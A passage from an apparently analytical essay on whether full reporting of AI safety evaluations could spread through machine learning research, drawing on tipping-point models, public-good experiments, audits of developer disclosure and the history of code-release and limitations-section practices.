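This is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only positive values of b/p, from 0.13 to 0.53. Suppose full reporting is as bad for an author as losing four weeks' work, and being completely out of step with her field is as bad as losing eight. Then c/p is 0.5 and the threshold is 75 per cent. If the two are equally bad for her, the threshold is 100 per cent, and if reporting is worse, she won't switch however many of her colleagues report. If authors were all alike, the committed group would have to reach the threshold on its own, so with a threshold of 75 per cent it would have to be a majority of the field.

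The change of sign also reverses the effect of pressure to conform. More pressure raises the threshold towards 50 per cent when the new behaviour is better for the individual, as in the baseline societies. It *lowers* the threshold towards 50 per cent when the new behaviour is worse, because the burden of reporting becomes small compared with the penalty for not conforming. A field with strong pressure to conform would be hard to change at first, but more likely to keep a burdensome practice once a majority had adopted it.

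De, Nau and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people give a weight m to conformity and 1 − m to their own payoff. In the sharpest version, conformity counts only for people in the majority, and a better norm can grow from a minority only if m is below d/(1 + d), where d is the norm's payoff advantage. With an advantage of 0.5, m has to be below a third. If the advantage is negative, the new behaviour shrinks until it disappears, whatever the value of m. The model contains no committed people, who could at least keep the behaviour alive.

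Costly reporting also removes the instigator's self-interested motive. In the experiment, a player who brought the change forward by two rounds enjoyed two more rounds of a better outcome. An author who considers only her own costs has no reason to bring the change forward, because she would have to bear those costs sooner. The people who start would have to value reporting for some other reason, such as its benefit to the public, and they could not count on self-interested volunteers to help, as they did in the experiment.

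### If colleagues penalise only silence

These high thresholds depend on a penalty for acting differently from others, which may not apply in publishing. In Andreoni's game a mismatch hurts both players, so a lone pioneer faces the full penalty. An author who reports fully while her colleagues stay silent bears the burden of reporting, but it isn't obvious that reviewers would also punish her for being unusual.

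The review *Modelling social norms* describes a mathematical model by López-Pérez in which only people who break a norm are penalised, in proportion to the share of people who follow it. In the case of reporting, an author who stays silent loses pq when a share q of her colleagues report, while an author who reports loses only c. Reporting is therefore the better choice once q exceeds c/p. If c/p is 0.1, the threshold is 10 per cent of the field, compared with 55 per cent under the earlier formula.

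The two cases are ends of a range. Let s be what an author would lose for standing out if she were the only one to report, and suppose that this loss shrinks in proportion as others join her. She then gains by reporting when pq > c + s(1 − q), or when

q > (c + s)/(p + s).

The table gives the resulting thresholds. None of these values comes from an experiment, and all assume that authors are alike.

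| Net cost of reporting (c/p) | Standing out costs a reporter as much as a silent author (s = p) | Half as much (s = p/2) | Nothing (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | Any share above zero |
| 0.1 | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 83% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The threshold depends mostly on how the field treats its first reporters when reporting is a small burden relative to the penalty for silence. When the burden is relatively large, their treatment matters much less, and the threshold is high in every column of the table. A committed minority of 10 or 20 per cent could set off a change by itself only in the upper right of the table.

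Even the last column may be optimistic, because it assumes that each reporting colleague adds equally to the penalty for silence. In Andreoni's game, critics became both more numerous and individually harsher as a colour spread. If critics of silent authors did the same, reporting would be worthwhile only when the share of colleagues who report exceeded the square root of c/p, and the threshold of 10 per cent would become 32 per cent. Early reporters would have even less influence if reviewers hardly noticed a missing safety section until most papers had one.

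Differences among authors could help or hinder the spread of reporting. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a threshold model for environmental behaviour in which the same intervention can tip a population, have little effect or provoke a backlash. Low costs make tipping more likely. So does a widespread dislike of being better off than others, because people who feel this way are uncomfortable leaving the work to their neighbours. A widespread dislike of being worse off makes tipping less likely, because people resent contributing when their neighbours benefit without doing so. An author who reports safety evaluations has good reason to feel this resentment when competing for jobs with colleagues who don't.

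Efferson adds that there may be no tipping point when a population consists of two groups whose identities depend on opposite behaviours. Most people then have either very low or very high thresholds, and a change that spreads through one group does not reach the other. It may even strengthen the other group's resistance, as happened when some people refused masks because others wore them. If researchers came to see full reporting as a sign of belonging to a safety faction, a committed minority could win over its allies quickly and make everyone else harder to persuade.

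### Committed contributors to a public good

When the penalty for not reporting never exceeds the net cost of reporting, reporting remains a public good problem. A committed minority might still have some influence, and both simulations and experiments offer evidence about how much.

*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) simulated 10,000 players, some of them committed to always cooperating. After each round, an ordinary player compared her payoff with another player's and was more likely to copy a player who had done better. In the stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's choice and both do best of all by cooperating, cooperation among ordinary players jumped from almost nothing to 100 per cent when about 15 per cent of the population was committed. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever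 the other player does, committed cooperators made little difference, even when they were half of the population.

Bicchieri's two rankings of an author's outcomes closely match a prisoner's dilemma when there is no norm and a coordination game like the stag hunt when there is one. A committed minority can therefore use a norm's incentives more easily than it can create them.

Cardillo and Masuda also simulated hawk-dove, a game in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of their partner's move. In that game, adding committed cooperators reduced cooperation among the other players, because defectors could exploit the committed ones. Reporting would have this structure if readers needed only a few good safety evaluations. A group that builds on a popular open model might skip its own tests because a more conscientious group had already published some.

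The bleak result for the prisoner's dilemma depends on how players copy one another and how they are connected. When players paid little attention to payoffs, committed cooperators gradually raised cooperation, because others sometimes copied them and they never copied anyone, but there was still no tipping point. When players instead copied others with a probability proportional to their payoffs, one committed player for every two ordinary ones could bring about full cooperation. A critical mass of about 25 per cent also appeared on networks where a few players had far more contacts than the rest, although this depended on adding up each player's payoffs across all her contacts, which favours the well connected. Researchers who imitate famous papers without working out what they would gain or lose would be easier to influence than players in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

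Real people are more responsive than most of the simulated ones. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors*, studied people who contribute to a public good in every round, whatever others do. In their main experiment, four players each received 60 units per round and could either keep or contribute them. A contribution gave 40 units to each of the four, including the contributor. Contributing therefore cost a player 20 units whatever the others did, but if all four contributed, each received 160 instead of 60.

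In some of the four-person groups, one member was a confederate who contributed in all 20 rounds. In the last five rounds, when contributions in such games usually collapse, the other members of these groups contributed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent in groups without a consistent contributor. In another experiment, the confederate was presented as either a doctoral student or a part-time secretary. Both raised contributions, and the doctoral student raised them more. Every participant who played with the secretary ranked her as the least influential member of the group.

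The size of these effects is less certain than it appears from the percentages, because of how Weber and Murnighan chose their comparison groups. In the first of these experiments, they dropped a control group in which one student had chosen to contribute in each of the first 18 rounds and his partners had contributed almost every time. Including that group would cut the difference over the last 16 rounds from about 2.6 contributions per person to 1.4. In the later experiment, five of the nine control groups contained natural consistent contributors, so the comparison used only the other four. Excluding such groups makes sense for comparing groups with and without a consistent contributor, but it weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

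One contributor in a group of four is also 25 per cent of the group, but is much more conspicuous than 25 per cent of a research field. Players saw a complete record of who had contributed and when, whereas readers of a paper cannot see the safety tests that its author ran but left out. The confederate also stayed until the end, so the experiment shows that she influenced the others, but not that they would have kept contributing without her, as tipping requires.

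The private return on a contribution mattered too. Weber and Murnighan reanalysed an earlier experiment in which each unit contributed returned either 0.75 or 0.30 units to every group member. At the higher return, members of groups with a consistent contributor gave much more than members of other groups, but at the lower return the amounts did not differ. This comparison is only a correlation, since the consistent contributors may have kept giving because their partners did. An author's own share of the public benefit from her safety report is probably tiny, so the lower return is the closer parallel.

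Consistent contributors usually earned more than people in groups without one, but they could never earn more than the other members of their own group. That is a reasonable outcome in a laboratory, but an author who reports safety evaluations competes for academic jobs with the colleagues who benefit from her example without following it.

Weber and Murnighan think that consistent contributors led others to contribute by changing what those others saw as appropriate. Across the two experiments, a stronger sense that contributing was right accounted for part of the effect, though participants answered the questions after playing and may have been justifying what they had already done. If this explanation is correct, a change in norms could help overcome the public good problem. *False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms* draws on a model by Traxler and Spichtig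 in which people weigh what they give up by contributing against guilt at breaking a norm, and the norm is to contribute only if enough others do. Each person then has a threshold, as in Granovetter's model. Guilt can discourage silence as a penalty would, even if reviewers notice nothing, but it has to outweigh weeks of work for enough authors to keep the change going.

### How to tell which kind of problem reporting is

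Nobody has yet established which of these descriptions fits machine learning, but this could be tested. One test could follow *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, which measured what participants in a group experiment expected others to contribute and what they thought others considered right, and then estimated how much each belief affected contributions.

A similar study could ask authors what they would do in two imaginary subfields where nine papers in ten report fully. In the first, nobody regards reporting as a duty and reviewers ignore it. In the second, most researchers think that everyone should report. If reporting is a convention, authors will report in both subfields, because matching their colleagues is reason enough. If it is a social norm, many will report only in the second, where colleagues think they should. If it is a public good problem,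 they will report in neither unless somebody pays or forces them to. Because people describe themselves generously, the experimenters should also give randomly chosen authors accurate information about what colleagues do or approve of, and check whether their next papers change.

An independent team could test for selective reporting without relying on authors' own accounts. It would run the same safety evaluations on every openly released model from a given year, including those whose papers reported none. If the models without reported evaluations fail much more often, authors are probably reporting when the results are favourable and they have little to lose. Under a strong norm, the two groups should have similar failure rates. Careful researchers may both build safer models and report more, so it would be fairest to compare papers from the same research group.

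Experimenters could also measure the penalties in the formulas by recruiting reviewers to score versions of one paper that differ only in the safety appendix: none, one with reassuring results, and one with an embarrassing failure rate. They would repeat this in subfields where reporting is rare and where it is common. The marks lost by the version without an appendix where reporting is common would indicate p, and any marks lost by the version with the embarrassing failure rate where reporting is rare would indicate s. If reviewers don't penalise a missing appendix even in subfields where most papers include one, then authors face no external penalty for leaving it out, and any tipping would have to come from guilt or a wish to conform.

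A conference that required full reporting and later dropped the rule would provide a natural experiment. If reporting had become a convention, it should continue, since each author would still want to match the others. If it had become a social norm, it should continue for as long as authors expected their colleagues to keep reporting and to disapprove of those who didn't, but it could break down once a few prominent papers left the results out and nobody objected. If reporting was still a public good problem and authors had complied only because of the rule, it should fall at the next deadline, starting with the authors who had the worst results.

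## How much do researchers and developers report now?

Some voluntary reporting has declined, although no rule was dropped. Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that developers publish much more about what their models can do than about the harm they might cause, and that several companies disclose less than they used to. There is less evidence on ordinary research papers, and nobody seems to have counted how many authors always report in full.

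### What developers publish with a model

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly independent studies and leaderboards. It assessed what each source reported on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups of people, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each topic, a source scored 0 if it contained nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 when they reported on their own models, while independent evaluators averaged 2.64.

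The gap probably overstates how much more thorough the independent evaluators were. The team found their studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a study found under "bias" almost certainly contained a bias evaluation, whereas a release report scored 0 for every topic it left out. But 0.77 is also too high for the release reports alone. The quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues give for them work out at 0.56 overall, so 0.77 presumably includes results that developers published later. On average, then, a release report gives a topic less than a vague mention. Academic developers scored only about a fifth of a point higher than companies.

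This audit is an incomplete guide to safety reporting. Three of its topics (the two kinds of cost, and labour) don't involve testing a model's behaviour, and the team left out tests for biological misuse. They also favoured well-known models and scored how much detail a source gave, not how good the evaluation was.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of risks in less depth. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other products build on.) For its third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored each company independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. These are some of the results for each company's main model:

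| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Which outsiders it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk evaluations | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard evaluations | 0 |

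Wan and colleagues think developers report more about capabilities than risks because a good capability score helps sell a model, while publishing a risk could help a customer sue.

Even the most detailed reports have large gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' checklist for chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the companies have since replaced. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or stated what result would have disproved its conclusions.

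Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to them. The best-reported test for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best for Claude 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues had chosen these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their leading model, or had written too little to compare. (The checklist came out after all three reports, so the companies weren't ignoring it.)

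One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI used an easy version, in which each question has one right answer, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. The test's creators later gave both models a harder version, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not that the easy one might hide a difference between the models. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

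### Reporting that faded

The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because Wan and colleagues changed most of the indicators in between. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and many of the revised ones were stricter. Four companies new to the Index also scored badly, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49. The researchers also had to assemble the evidence themselves for six companies that submitted no report, and such companies scored about half as much as the rest.

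Cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had previously disclosed are more convincing. AI21 Labs published the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the categories of harmful behaviour it considered, but Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the Index.

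Reuel and colleagues scored every year on the same scale, which makes the scores easier to compare over time. The table groups their quarterly averages by period. Its last column averages the scores for the four topics that involve testing a model's behaviour: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance and privacy.

| Models released | Number | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content | Four behavioural topics |
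|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 27 | 1.52 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| January–September 2025 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Environmental reporting fell steeply, bias reporting fell by nearly half, and reporting on sensitive content barely changed. The fall in bias reporting may not last, since the average for the final quarter was 1.09, the highest since early 2023. Part of the overall change must come from newcomers, because the later periods include many more developers. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines across successive models from the same developer. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

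The team interviewed ten people who had worked on models at companies and non-profit organisations, and their explanations fit this pattern. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that firms preferred to publish nothing rather than look bad. Another said that, in the current political climate, bias was something "we downplay". Interviewees thought reporting on sensitive content had held up because such content is easier to measure and because a model that produces hate speech embarrasses the business customers who use it. One person at a company said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can't show how common these motives are, but the motives may explain why topics with similar scores before 2023 diverged afterwards.

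The average score for reporting environmental impact fell from 2.1 for the nine models released between April and September 2022 to 0.2 for the 33 models released in the same months of 2025. The 2022 average might have looked like evidence that a norm had taken hold. If developers faced any penalty for leaving the topic out, it was evidently too small to stop them. In their remarks about the environment and bias, the interviewees mention that reporting is awkward, but they don't mention any penalty for not reporting.

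A committed minority could therefore make reporting widespread without making it a norm. If authors report only because it takes little effort or helps their image, they will stop once those reasons no longer hold. This may be especially likely with safety evaluations, because the results tend to become more embarrassing as models become more capable of harm.

It isn't clear whether developers were reacting to one another. Each company may have responded separately to the same political and commercial pressures, or each may have felt freer to stop once its rivals had. Only the second would be tipping, and it would be tipping away from reporting. Wan and colleagues offer a hint that companies do compare themselves with one another. Five of the largest developers all scored in the middle of the Index, and the researchers suggest that these firms want to avoid a very low ranking but see little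 to gain from a very high one. If so, companies have a reason to avoid being conspicuously secretive but little reason to report fully.

### What research papers leave out

No large audit covers safety evaluations in academic papers. The nearest one, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), checked whether papers reported a simpler detail, the date on which researchers ran their tests. It identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and could examine the full text of 4,757. Only 877 of these, or 18.4 per cent, gave the date. The date matters because companies keep changing the model behind a product's name, so a result for "ChatGPT" may describe a system that no longer exists.

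Most of these papers are not about safety, and many come from outside machine learning, with medicine the largest field. A language model extracted the dates and was told not to guess them from clues such as the submission date. The low figure is still informative because reporting a date takes one line and embarrasses nobody. The burdens that discourage full safety reporting, such as weeks of work and an ugly failure rate, can't explain why four papers in five leave the date out. More likely, the authors didn't think of it and no reviewer asked. Reviewers may also overlook a missing safety appendix.

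Reporting habits can also differ sharply between details that take about the same effort to report. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers on medical uses of language models, all in leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9 per cent gave the model's version and 50.9 per cent gave the date, but only 6.3 per cent stated whether the model could search the web. Authors seem to have thought that every paper must include the version but that nobody would look for web access. A convention of reporting such details might spread without requiring much extra effort from anyone. Full safety reporting would be harder to establish because most of it takes more effort.

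Navaie looked at papers much closer to the subject, but only ten of them. All were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Navaie coded them alone, as a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. Nine discussed their limitations in more than a stock sentence or two. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, one met the standard for disclosing its materials, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim.

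Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. Navaie gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 per cent for independent verification. If one alignment paper in ten cited such a check, a sample of ten would still include none about a third of the time. The interval for complete reporting is wider, from 1.8 to 40.4 per cent, so the share of thorough reporters could be above or below the 25 per cent threshold in Centola's experiment. The planned study would narrow the interval, but if three papers in 30 reported completely, it would still run from about 3 to 26 per cent.

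The result for independent verification is also weak evidence of whether authors are candid. To pass, researchers would have had to find outsiders willing to check a new paper before publication, which is much more than reporting their own tests. The results for adversarial tests are more useful here. All four papers on attack testing and robustness reported such tests, and none of the six on other subjects did. Ten papers can give only a hint, but the split fits the concern that a practice can become routine in one part of a field without spreading to others.

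Much safety testing may never be made public. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, most of them in industry. Those in industry said they based real decisions on internal attack tests, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Several interviewees didn't know whether anyone was using the benchmarks they had released. Academics who publish careful safety work may also see little sign that it made a difference, which would make it harder to keep going.

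All of these audits count only what authors chose to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. The true rate of full reporting must therefore be lower than the rates these audits found.

### Is there already a committed minority?

There seems to be no published count of researchers who always report their safety evaluations. The audits count documents, models and companies. A survey finding that 10 per cent of papers report fully would not show whether the field has a committed minority, because a tenth of researchers might report fully every time, or every researcher might do so in one paper out of ten.

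The figures for companies are rough, but they suggest that reporting is low. Reuel and colleagues give average scores for a sample of 16 developers. A developer that always reported every topic in detail would score 3, but the highest scorer, Google, averaged 1.3. Commitment to a single topic may be more common. Meta, for example, averaged 2.75 on environmental cost but only 0.5 on privacy and 0 on labour.

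IBM looks like a better candidate. It scored 95 on the 2025 Index, up from 64 the year before, while most other companies were becoming more secretive. It was also the only company to publish risk evaluations that outsiders could repeat. But IBM may report this much because it is profitable. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products and so want to know more about it. IBM advertises its models on this basis. Its example shows that a large developer can disclose almost everything on the Index's list and stay in business, but not that any developer would do so at a loss.

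To find committed researchers, someone would have to follow the same people from paper to paper. The first step would be to take a random sample of authors who regularly release or test models and score all their papers over several years against a checklist like STREAM, extended to other kinds of risk. Where authors have released their evaluation code, the scorers could also check it for tests that the paper leaves out.

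The researchers would then need to rule out luck, because an author who reports at random half the time has a one-in-eight chance of reporting in three papers in a row, and a one-in-64 chance of reporting in six. Meta's record on bias shows the danger of judging too early, since after Llama 2 it would have passed as a consistent reporter of bias evaluations. But a study limited to authors with at least six papers would miss most doctoral students, who have the most to lose from reporting an honest failure rate. It would be better to include them and estimate how many of their short, perfect records are due to chance.

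An author who always reports safety evaluations may not be committed to doing so, since she may report only because everyone around her does. Papers are better evidence when she had a reason not to report, such as bad results, a conference that didn't ask for them, or reviewers' recent rejection of a similar paper. Moves between research groups would be especially useful evidence. If a student leaves a laboratory where full reporting is routine for one where it is rare and still reports fully, the commitment is probably hers. If she stops, it was probably her old laboratory's or its director's.

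Such a study would be large but feasible. If about 5 per cent of authors were committed, the researchers would have to follow roughly 450 people to estimate that share to within two percentage points. At six papers each, that makes 2,700 papers, which is fewer than Gringras and Salahshoor processed with a language model. People would still have to check a sample of the scores. For each subfield, the study should report the committed group's share of authors and its share of the papers that others read and cite. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the whole field might be 20 per cent of the people who test language models for dangerous capabilities, and a campaign that began there would need to recruit far fewer people.

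## How did earlier reporting practices spread in machine learning?

Nobody seems to have followed individual authors in this way for any reporting practice, but counts of papers over time exist for several. Over the past decade, machine learning researchers took up releasing their code, listing the limitations of their work and, for one year, describing its possible effects on society. Comparing when each practice spread with when conferences began to ask for it gives a rough test of what made it spread.

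If a reporting practice was already growing before any rule required it, authors were responding to something else, possibly to one another, as they must for a tipping point to occur. A conference mandate explains the spread of a practice that was rare until the conference required it and nearly universal right afterwards.

Timing can mislead about why a practice spread, though. Authors may take it up independently, because better tools make it easier or because it brings them citations. The field has also grown so fast that many authors in recent counts are newcomers who never had an old habit to give up. And organisers may write a rule because a practice is already popular, and the rule is then credited with a rise that would have happened anyway.

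### Code release rose before the checklists

Among reporting practices, code sharing has the longest record. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences for seven details that help others repeat an experiment. Among papers with experiments, the share that linked to their code rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to 69 per cent in 2024. In 2019, when this rise was well under way, NeurIPS became the first of the five to introduce a reproducibility checklist, a set of questions about what a paper reports. The share of NeurIPS papers with code grew by about 5.0 percentage points annually before the checklist and 4.9 after it.

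In 15 of the 35 combinations of seven details and five conferences, reporting grew faster after the checklist than before, which is no more than chance would produce. This comparison would miss a one-time rise in reporting that left yearly growth unchanged. It can also understate the effect on details that most papers already gave, since a share of 90 per cent has little room to grow. But checklists can't explain why code release was rising by 4 or 5 percentage points a year before they existed.

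The exception was a description of the hardware that ran the experiment. Growth in reporting it sped up at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS it went from 0.8 points a year to 11.7. With seven details examined, there is about a one in five chance that at least one would speed up at all five conferences by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for a change as large as the one at NeurIPS. Naming the hardware is as easy and harmless as giving the date of a test, and a checklist may work best on details like these, which authors simply forget.

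The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. On Coakley and colleagues' figures, the number of experimental papers without code nearly quadrupled over the decade, from roughly 940 to 3,500, but their share fell from 87 to 31 per cent. Code sharing therefore probably spread more through newcomers who adopted it from the start than through established authors who changed their minds. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to establish a reporting norm, because a practice that depended on a few veterans would have become rare as the field grew.

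Better tools for sharing code are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since researchers in other fields have them too. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found that only 12.2 per cent of 3,967 medical papers on prediction models shared their code. Medical researchers are more cautious because they often work with confidential records, but they could still share their code without the patients' data.

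### An expectation without a requirement

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS tried together in 2019. Every author had to fill in a reproducibility checklist, though "no" was an acceptable answer. Volunteers from 73 institutions tried to reproduce 173 accepted papers, often as student projects. Under a new policy, the conference also expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm.

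These are the shares of papers with code at that conference and the two before it:

| Conference | Policy on code | At submission | In final versions of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and a factor in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

A gain of about 25 points in one year is some five times the usual growth in Coakley and colleagues' data. Part of it may come from a looser definition, because Pineau and colleagues relied at least partly on authors' own answers. Of the submissions whose authors said they had provided code, only 71.5 per cent had a reviewer who confirmed it. (Some of the other reviewers may not have looked.)

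The rest of the gain fits Bicchieri's account of how norms work. By announcing that it expected code, NeurIPS told each author what other authors would probably do and what the organisers thought they should do. The rise wasn't spontaneous, though the conference didn't force anyone to submit code. ICML's chairs, Chaudhuri and Salakhutdinov, were gentler still, telling authors twice in *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy* that submitting code was optional. A blog post about that policy, *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*, argued that the option could only help, since it benefited authors who could share code without hurting those who couldn't.

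Some authors had real reasons not to share their code or data. The NeurIPS organisers most often heard the objections that data could be confidential, that software could belong to an employer, that some experiments needed too much computing power for anyone to repeat, and that other people would copy mistakes in the code instead of finding them. The first two also apply to safety evaluations, and an author could add that publishing a detailed test might help an attacker. An expectation allows for such exceptions, but it also allows authors to decline simply because they prefer not to comply.

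### What authors gain from releasing code

The soft approach may have worked because releasing code often benefits the author. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. Other researchers can download the code and build on it, and they cite the paper when they do.

Reviewers also valued code. At NeurIPS 2019, they reported 5,298 times that a paper had come with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they wished code had been available. Papers submitted with code also received higher scores, a link very unlikely to be due to chance.

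That doesn't show that code raises scores. A group with the time and staff to tidy its code before the deadline probably had time to improve the paper as well. Some topics may also attract both more code and more lenient reviewers. Pineau and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss a similar link between checklist answers and acceptance. They also found the reverse pattern when comparing industry with academia, since industry authors were less likely to supply code at submission but more likely to have their papers accepted. The citation figures have the same weakness, because well-known laboratories may release more code and also attract more citations whatever they release.

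Many authors shared code for reasons other than pleasing reviewers. The share of papers with code rose from 40 per cent of submissions to 74.4 per cent of accepted papers. For selection alone to explain that rise, a paper with code would have needed more than four times the chance of acceptance of a paper without it. It is much more likely that authors added code after acceptance, when it could no longer affect the decision. They may have wanted citations, or felt that they ought to do what the conference expected.

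If the benefits of releasing code outweigh the drawbacks for an author, she has reason to do it even when nobody else does. A practice like that can spread without a critical mass, so its success is weak evidence that a committed minority could spread full reporting of safety evaluations, which may well leave an author worse off.

Researchers have shared code more readily than details that could weaken their papers' claims. At NeurIPS in December 2018, Joelle Pineau presented a survey of 50 papers from that year on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. She found that 55 per cent linked to code, but only 5 per cent used a significance test, which checks whether an apparent improvement could be luck. The following year, researchers answered for 36 per cent of NeurIPS submissions that error bars, which show the uncertainty in a result, did not apply, although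 only about 9 per cent of submissions were mainly theoretical. Reporting a failed safeguard is more like reporting a wide error bar than sharing code, because it can weaken a paper's claims.

### Stuck at about half

Recent counts suggest that code release has stopped spreading. Hicsonmez and colleagues extracted the links from papers at five machine learning and computer vision conferences, tried to download each repository, and used a language model to check whether it contained code for training or testing the paper's model. The percentages below come from the counts in their appendix.

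| Conference | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (vision) | 39% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV (vision, odd years only) | 42% | 48% | – | 41% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| ICML | 31% | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 46% | 51% | 49% |

It is safer to say that code sharing levelled off in 2025 than that it declined. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline at all five conferences, but their counts show a clear fall only at ICCV, small falls at CVPR and NeurIPS, and no real change at ICLR and ICML. The counts for 2021 and 2025 are also inexact, because links from 2021 have had longer to break and researchers with papers from late 2025 had had little time to post their code when the team checked.

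These shares are much lower than the 69 per cent that Coakley and colleagues found for 2024, mainly because a paper can link to a repository that is empty or has disappeared. The share is lower still when only links in the abstract count. *Paper2Code* (2025) found such links in 19.5 per cent of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. Whether most papers released code that year therefore depends on how release is defined.

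Code release looks more like the case in Granovetter's model where the spread stops partway than like a convention that has fully tipped, which should have kept spreading towards everyone. The remaining researchers need a stronger push than their colleagues' example provides. Some work for companies that want to protect an advantage. Others have no time to tidy their code, or the student who wrote it has left. Hicsonmez and colleagues consider most of these excuses poor, but acknowledge that the research community still accepts papers without code. The penalty for not releasing code is evidently too small to persuade the other half to do it.

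A few researchers are trying to penalize papers without code themselves. Hicsonmez and colleagues know of others in the field who have decided never to compare their methods with such papers. They come close to being a committed minority, and besides setting an example, they deprive the authors they leave out of some of the comparisons and citations those authors hoped to gain by publishing. Nobody has counted them or measured whether their refusal has changed anyone's behaviour. The equivalent for safety would be to refuse to build on models whose developers had not published full evaluations, which would be a considerable sacrifice if the best models were among them.

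Even authors who release code often do the minimum. Some repositories have contained nothing but the words "code coming soon" for more than a year, and reviewers sometimes give credit for the promise. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that 80 per cent of authors with a repository had not packaged their code so that others could easily install it. NeurIPS had advised authors to include files listing the other software their programs need, but its papers included these files no more often than papers at ICML or ICLR.

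### Limitations sections arrived with a rule

Researchers in natural language processing, the part of the field that deals with human language, adopted limitations sections much more abruptly. These sections, which describe the limitations of a paper's work, were optional at the leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, until EMNLP required them in 2022 and ACL in 2023. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,067 papers with such sections from 2020 to 2025. Before the requirement, fewer than one paper in ten had one. At EMNLP, the share was 97.8 per cent in 2022 and had reached 100 per cent by 2025.

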